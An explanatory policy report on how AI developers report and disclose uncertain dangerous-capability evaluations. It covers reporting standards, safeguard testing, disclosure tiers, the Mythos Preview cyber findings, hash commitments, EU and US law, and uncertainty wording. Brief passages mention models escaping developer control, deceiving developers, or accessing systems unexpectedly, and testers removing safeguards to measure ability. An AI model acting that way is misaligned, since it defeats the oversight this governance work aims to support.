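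A report must also describe the results that would have led to a different conclusion, and state whether the company had registered them publicly or with a credible outsider. In one of the standard's examples, a company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model increases novices' success rate by 30 percentage points, and another is that most of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

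Companies have tended to publish a threshold for each test without a rule for combining the results. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, which scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. Outsiders could not have worked out in advance what that mixed result would mean. A rule for combining results can also turn out to be wrong, but STREAM allows a company to change its interpretation afterwards if it acknowledges the change.

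STREAM is more lenient about forecasts. A report should predict how much the model might improve over three to six months with better elicitation, and when a model in the same family might reach a threshold. But a company can meet the second requirement by stating whether its next release might be close to the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that already make such forecasts, although OpenAI's "on the cusp" remark about biology was too vague to check.

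The rule on disagreement is stricter. In STREAM's example, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to the conclusion, and the company publishes each person's reasons and how it addressed those reasons. Anthropic's February 2026 account of its staff survey would have been much more credible in this form.

A company that wants to warn the public within a day can't complete a full STREAM report. But it knows its score ranges, the model version and its testing methods before the results come in, so it could publish much of this information with the warning.

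### How three reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed. For each company's best-reported test, they found:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
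| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria (a total that seems to count alternatives once), 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three companies, and eight of those were fully met. No company met the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. The missing conditions matter most when a company says it can't rule out a capability, because readers can't tell what evidence would have let it do so.

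One of the study's examples shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version that required models to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but a warning that the easier format might be saturated would have helped.

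Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledged that the virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

All three graders had helped to write STREAM. They limited the risk of bias by having two people grade most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. They also thought reporting had generally become more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra supports this, since it listed indicative thresholds beside the scores.

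A bigger limitation is that the first version of STREAM, which still appears to be the latest, covers only benchmarks. It leaves out the uplift trials and expert assessments that companies have relied on in close cases. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They also found the other tests harder to interpret, because companies gave too little information about what the results meant.

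Outside testers have started to publish some of this information themselves. SecureBio disclosed in its public report on GPT-5.5 that it had access to two pre-release versions for about a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. Readers therefore know that the filters didn't lower the scores. SecureBio follows published principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It plans to keep publishing independently of developers when that would help transparency.

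### Do the results support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that companies' test reports mostly don't support their claims. Companies published high scores and called their models safe without explaining why the scores were reassuring. OpenAI concluded that its models weren't good enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but deep research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI hadn't said what score would worry it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of three tests on simulated networks, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had generally done better on the three but gave no figure.

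Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were eliciting their models' capabilities badly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. Google DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts.

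One reader replied that companies need very high bars because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, which real projects do. A model could therefore match experts on a test and still be of limited use to an attacker. This is a good reason to set a high bar, but it doesn't justify leaving the bar unexplained. The reader agreed that Anthropic had been unclear and couldn't see why it considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4. Another reader said Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws and blamed low hacking scores on the testers' lack of skill.

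Stein-Perlman himself doubted that better reports would matter much, because he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' decisions. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are a counterexample, since the company imposed them after seeing the test results. His main complaint was still fair in 2025, and companies can explain how they interpret a score without any new testing.

### Results before and after safeguards

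A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards worked. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test and report on both a version without safeguards and the version they release. Together, the results distinguish four cases:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
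|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | Perhaps safe now, but a stronger model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Restricted access may be safe, but theft would be a serious danger |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | The company must improve the safeguards before any release |

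Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models that were already public. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then rewrote some of the questions as dangerous requests and kept 39. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Judged by knowledge scores alone, the two models would have seemed equally risky. With 39 requests, 10–15% is only four to six answers, so the small differences among the three more cautious models mean little.

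Some people object that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model may have the ability, and the company will then need to know whether its safeguards work. They also acknowledge that a version without safeguards would be more dangerous if stolen, and recommend restricting access to it.

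Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training to remove refusals had made it slightly worse. This is another reason to publish both scores. When a company warns about an unreleased model, the score without safeguards is more urgent, since it shows what the model could do for someone who stole it.

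### Who should see the dangerous details

Complete openness could help attackers. A detailed account of a biology test might reveal which pathogen the testers had in mind or which prompts drew out the most useful answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the big AI companies, divides the information by recipient:

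| Recipients | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, outlines of how testers enhanced the model |
| Those responsible for safeguarding the model and, where appropriate, government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

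Some items can move between tiers depending on the results. Some experts told the Forum that a company claiming a model lacks an ability should be more open than usual, since it has less to withhold and outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the company might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This is sensible for security, but it makes alarming claims the hardest for the public to check. It also leaves a gap when results are inconclusive. A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability hasn't shown whether the details are harmless or dangerous, so it could cite the uncertainty to withhold almost everything.

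The tiers also conflict with STREAM, which requires a detailed public account of elicitation. The Forum placed such details in the middle tier because its experts couldn't agree on making them public, though it suggested that companies could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation. However, under STREAM a company may leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. The statement has to specify what the third party saw and concluded, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic, because with a bare endorsement readers would simply have to trust a second organisation.

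### Warning defenders before the public

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for dangerous AI abilities after interviewing 66 experts. Whoever finds evidence of such an ability would report it to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders, such as the agencies and companies responsible for critical infrastructure.

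O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company discovering, partway through training, that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator and tightens its security. The US cybersecurity agency checks the result, and the government and company then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

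Anthropic faced roughly this situation with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It restricted the model to organisations that could repair important software. The security expert Bruce Schneier put their number at about 50 in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). But Anthropic chose these organisations itself and announced the ability publicly the same day.

The proposal relies on attackers not knowing that the ability exists or not having access to a model that has it. A public warning tells them that it exists, so protection then depends on preventing theft and on how soon someone else builds a similar model. But the warning also reaches defenders whom the company would never have thought to invite. Many of the experts also thought that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague, which could lead companies to send a coordinator too many minor reports or to withhold important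 ones. A category for unconfirmed evidence, with the company's own estimate of how strong the evidence is, would help with both problems.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details and admitted that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

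The published evidence was still substantial. Anthropic had reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and explained step by step how an attacker could use it to crash a machine. It also disclosed that the successful run cost under $50, but that the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. These figures are more informative than OpenAI's later account of Astra, which didn't give the number of attempts.

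Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Schneier said Mythos Preview had found these flaws, but Opus 4.6 had found them, and Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version. The result is therefore strong evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known flaws, but it doesn't show whether the model can find new ones.

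Anthropic's estimate of the total is less certain. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic reasoned that if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sent the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 probably weren't a random sample. Agreement about severity also doesn't show that the model could exploit a flaw. Anthropic acknowledged that the model failed to exploit one in the software that separates customers on a shared cloud server.

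In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't test the model and that the human role was unclear. Anthropic had partly answered the second objection by describing the basic prompt, which amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. It also wrote that in almost all cases people hadn't intervened after that, but outsiders couldn't verify this account.

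### Proving later what a company knew

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some withheld findings, including one for the cloud software flaw. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write another document with the same hash.

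This lets a company commit to a finding without revealing it:

1. Anthropic writes a report on the flaw, calculates its hash and publishes only the hash.
2. The software's maintainers repair the flaw.
3. Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can calculate its hash. If it matches, Anthropic had exactly that report when it published the hash.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the document is accurate or that the model worked alone, though the maintainers can check the flaw itself. A company could also publish 100 hashes and later reveal only the ten most impressive documents. Anthropic guarded against this by promising to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw it reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August 2026. Readers can count the hashes whose documents are still unrevealed after their deadlines.

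Companies could use the same method for test results, but they should add a long random string to the document before hashing it and keep the string secret until publication. Otherwise, anyone could work out a score given in whole percentages by calculating the hashes for all 101 possible values and seeing which one matched.

OpenAI could have published a hash of a document containing Astra's early scores and its experts' estimates on 7 August, then released the document in September. Readers could then have checked that OpenAI hadn't rewritten its early evidence to fit the outcome, although the hash wouldn't have helped them judge the warning in August. A company could also publish a hash of its score ranges before running a test, to prove later that it hadn't changed them.

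### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried Anthropic most and was one of the company's main reasons for restricting access.

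Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, supports that concern. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and hadn't caused a catastrophe, but a few weeks without one after a release is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

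The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of new flaws rose after Anthropic gave its partners access, but so did spending on the search. A company that spends ten times as much looking for flaws will probably find more of them even with an older model.

Anthropic's own tests roughly separate the two effects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. At the two lowest levels of severity, Opus 4.6 and a similar model each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, complete control of the program, the older models never succeeded and Mythos Preview succeeded ten times. Mythos Preview was thus moderately better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion, although giving each model one run doesn't guarantee equal spending.

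## What the law requires when results are incomplete

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States clearly requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model may have crossed a capability threshold. Most legal duties begin when a company releases the model. Before then, the company may have to inform regulators, but usually in confidence and often weeks or months after the first worrying result.

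| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with its first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### Tiers, margins and forecasts in the European Union

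According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way.

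The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available in full as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, uses "systemic risk tiers" to mean roughly capability thresholds. Each company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

"Measurable" still leaves a lot of room for judgement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on an earlier draft of the Code, includes a tier for models that can carry out cyberattacks as sophisticated as a state's without costing more than human experts would. A company could measure the cost, but experts could disagree about whether an attack was that sophisticated.

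The Code has stricter requirements for handling uncertainty. When a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, later improvements in the model and attackers getting around safeguards. It must also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. If a company predicted that a tier was two years away and then reached it in six months, it should use a wider margin next time. Google's alert thresholds are one way to build in this margin.

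A company may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. If it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before that happens. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 did. But the company can meet that burden with good safeguards, so it doesn't necessarily have to decide whether the model reached the tier.

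The Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. OpenAI's public prediction that its models would cross a threshold "in the near future" would probably be too vague. A forecast that gave a 50% chance by June and a 90% chance by December would be specific enough to check later.

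### What the AI Office receives, and when

Each company puts its tiers and forecasts in a safety framework. Within five business days of approving the framework or an update to it, the company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Before releasing a model in the EU, the company must also write a Model Report that justifies its view that the risk is acceptable, gives details of the safety margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Describing these conditions would be an improvement, because in 2025 none of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion.

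The Model Report must include all relevant test results and how the company elicited them, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also explain uncertainties about how people will use the model. The AI Office should receive the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, but must supply an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification, the margin and the conditions, so the company can't postpone explaining why it thinks the model is safe.

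The public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information. A published Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the results, but the Code doesn't specifically require companies to publish their forecasts.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and normally requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own. A company that follows the Code may therefore have worrying but incomplete results for about a month. The Code endorses precaution where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment, but it has no special procedure for telling the AI Office about such results.

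The rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026, one year after they took effect, and will become enforceable for existing models in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

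### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. The law's main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses its thresholds. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for testing doesn't count as releasing it, so a company can commission months of outside tests before it must publish a report.

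The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to disclose such assessments publicly (California Assembly analysis, 2025).

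SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than many companies' thresholds do. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes attacks without human help, fits this definition fairly well. Google's cybersecurity threshold covers helping human attackers, so a model could reach it without creating a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

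A large developer must also follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives some legal force to promises such as OpenAI's to halt development of a Critical model, if they are in the framework the developer publishes under the law. But the law doesn't settle whether a finding of "cannot rule out" triggers the duty to halt. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Google's statement that it "aims" to share information with governments would be very hard to enforce.

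### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. She had signed an earlier version in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law, using the same definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk and requiring a similar framework, transparency report and confidential summary of risks from internal use.

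There are three important differences. New York's regulator has to agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule for the summaries, while in California the company can set one itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation but $3 million for each later one. And New York gives companies much less time to report incidents:

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
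| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning that the model was involved | Discovering the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| A worrying test result alone | No report | No report | No report |

New York's reporting deadline can start running before a company is sure that an incident has happened. The EU Code also requires a report when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. So lawmakers and regulators already require reports based on incomplete evidence for incidents, but not for dangerous capabilities. An early report about a capability could give people time to prevent the harm.

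### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law. A federal law could override SB 53, and the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws. As of July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the proposal as not enacted.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. In December, the companies agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and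 they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

An auditor who saw unpublished test results could make a preliminary disclosure much more credible. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what the auditors find. The controls also seem to concern how models behave more than what they can do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

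A separate executive order from June created a process for the government to review powerful models before release, which could give officials early warning of a dangerous capability. The order provides for a 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the thresholds for review weren't public. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework, which it described as voluntary.

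### A worrying result on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, a company sees test results suggesting that an unreleased model may be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. The company is large enough for both state laws to apply, and it has signed the EU Code and the accord. Its programmers already use the model. It plans to release the model on 1 March, and its next summaries for California and New York are due on 31 March.

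| Who must hear from the company | What it must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A transparency report | 1 March |
| EU AI Office | An updated framework, if the result makes the old one inadequate | Five business days after the company approves the update |
| EU AI Office | A Model Report | 1 March, or 22 March with the permitted delay |
| California and New York | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | 31 March |
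| White House | Nothing under the accord's dated commitments | None |

The company doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company on Monday, but it must look into the result, follow its own framework and, under the EU Code, check that the risk is still acceptable before continuing development. OpenAI did more than this with Astra when it warned the public and voluntarily notified the White House.

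The EU AI Office could be the first regulator to learn of the possible capability. If the company approves an updated framework on 25 January, it must give the update to the AI Office by 1 February, four weeks before the release. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for approving the update. Its example grounds for reassessing a framework include a model that "has developed or is likely to develop" materially different capabilities. If the company puts the chance at 30%, it could argue that the capability isn't yet "likely".

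The states might have to wait much longer. Even without delays, they would get the company's summary on 31 March, 79 days after the first result. The summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a few alarming test scores may not count as one. If the company hasn't finished an assessment by then, it could leave the matter for the next summary on 30 June, 170 days after the first result. As with OpenAI's duty to halt, the company can delay this obligation by taking longer to reach a conclusion.

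A company that never releases a model never owes the public a transparency report on it. Anthropic disclosed its unreleased Model 2 in a Risk Report, which its own policy requires, but another company could keep a similar model secret from the public while sending the states confidential summaries.

The legal requirements would change if the model attacked another company's network during the tests. The EU Code would require the developer to report a serious breach within five days. California and New York would require a report only in narrower circumstances, such as when the attack caused catastrophic harm or the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

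### Liability for saying too much, too little or nothing

California prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban has an exception for statements that a developer makes in good faith, provided they are reasonable in the situation. This exception doesn't cover a reassuring claim that a company sincerely believed but had no reasonable basis for making. New York will have the same ban and exception from January.

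This is probably how the California ban would apply to different statements on that Monday, although courts could read it differently:

| What the company says | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We have ruled out this capability" | Misleading, and hard to defend as reasonable |
| "We cannot rule it out", while privately thinking the chance is 90% | Literally true, but perhaps misleading |
| "We put the chance at 30%, based on three tests" | Protected if the estimate is honest and reasonable, even if the model proves harmless |
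| "Our model has crossed the threshold", said mainly to impress customers | Misleading if the evidence is thin, because the ban also covers exaggerated danger |
| Nothing | Not a false or misleading statement |

The ban therefore discourages false reassurance and hype, and the exception gives good protection to a careful warning. But a warning still carries some legal risk, while silence before release carries almost none. With invented numbers, suppose that a warning has a 1% chance of leading to the maximum $1 million penalty and a false reassurance has a 20% chance. The expected penalties are:

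silence: $0

careful warning: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

false reassurance: 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

A company that considered only these penalties would stay silent, although the fines are a weak deterrent because they are tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million. An investigation would be a stronger deterrent because it could expose internal emails and damage the company's reputation. A cautious lawyer might advise waiting for conclusive results, particularly if the company would have to contradict an earlier statement.

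The ban works better at release because a company can no longer stay silent. It must publish its risk assessment or face a penalty, and the ban gives it a reason to make that assessment accurate. Lawmakers weakened both effects of the ban late in the process. They added the good-faith exception, which makes early warnings safer, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which reduces the penalty a company risks by giving false reassurance. The California Assembly analysis records both changes.

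A company that stays silent also faces some risk. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can also report materially false or misleading statements about a company's framework. If a company had publicly said its models were far from a threshold, repeating that claim after Monday's results would be risky, and its own testers could report it.

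Regulators could encourage early warnings by stating that a preliminary disclosure counts as reasonable if the company labels it as preliminary and describes its evidence fairly. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it could also try to discourage silence by requiring companies to notify the state confidentially within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. In the example, if Monday's results supported such a belief, the state would hear by Thursday instead of at the end of March.

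## How readers understand words and numbers for uncertainty

A literally true statement such as "we cannot rule it out" can mislead people, depending on how they understand the phrase. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long had to report unsettled findings to people who must act on them, and both groups have official vocabularies for this. Psychologists have tested how readers understand these words.

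### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) calls these likelihood and confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and expert agreement as low, medium or high, then combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

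Probability needs to be kept separate from confidence in that probability. The chance that a coin lands heads is 50%, and confidence in that figure is very high, so another toss will hardly change it. A company might also put the chance that a barely tested model is dangerous at 50%, but one good test could move that estimate to 5% or 95%.

US intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is better known as ICD 203. It also separates likelihood from confidence, but its likelihood terms have different ranges:

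| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

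Intelligence analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". In its February 2026 staff survey, Anthropic used "unlikely" for anything below 50%. A company that uses the word without giving a range therefore leaves readers to guess which probabilities it means.

The two systems also differ on when to give a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve likelihood terms mainly for findings that deserve high confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors should report only the levels of evidence and agreement. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, many early warnings about AI models would contain no probability.

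ICD 203 suits such warnings better. Analysts must report in time for people to act, and they "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should explain what causes their uncertainty, which signs would change their view and how the judgement differs from earlier ones. Under this last rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it moved from "cannot rule out" to "may meet" in its statements about Astra.

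ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This is because a hurried reader of a sentence like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

Neither system is ready to copy unchanged. National Intelligence University notes that the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms for confidence without explaining them, and ICD 203 still doesn't define high or low confidence. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC reports, points out that the panel hasn't updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

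### What readers make of the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words for probability, some could also look up the official ranges in a table, and others saw a range printed beside each word.

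| Term | Official range | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to be less extreme than intended. Without numbers in the text, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean the same as "unlikely", and a quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the official ranges in the text reduced the share of estimates that fell outside them from 53% to 41%, but misunderstanding was still common.

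The separate table helped less. For the four terms above, the share of readers who gave a range entirely within the official one was 6% without a table and 13.5% with one. A company that defines its terms in an appendix to a system card should expect similarly modest results.

The pattern also appears outside Illinois. According to Fordham University, Budescu and researchers in 24 countries later tested more than 11,000 people in 17 languages. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled how often people interpreted the most extreme terms correctly.

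Companies more often use words such as "may" and "could", which have no official range. In a study by Engelmann and Hahn (2014), *An Empirically Grounded Approach to Extend the Linguistic Coverage and Lexical Diversity*, 86 people, most of them German speakers, rated such words in scientific sentences. On average, they rated "may" at 50%, "could" at 51% and "possible" at 56%. They rated "examine whether" at 57%, although the phrase does not indicate what the answer is. People may therefore read "we are examining whether the model has reached the threshold" as a claim of slightly better than even odds.

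People disagree widely around these averages. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", although the official British definition is 40–50%. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the public, but there is little reason to think other people would agree more.

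### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Two phrases can convey the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. "There is a chance" points readers to the event happening, while "it is not certain" points them to it not happening. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this directionality.

Directionality affects how people combine forecasts. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen et al., 2022) found that two phrases pointing towards an event reinforced each other and raised people's estimates, even when each phrase conveyed a low probability. Two phrases pointing away from the event lowered their estimates. Raising an estimate makes sense when two forecasters have independent evidence, but not when a company says "may" twice based on the same tests.

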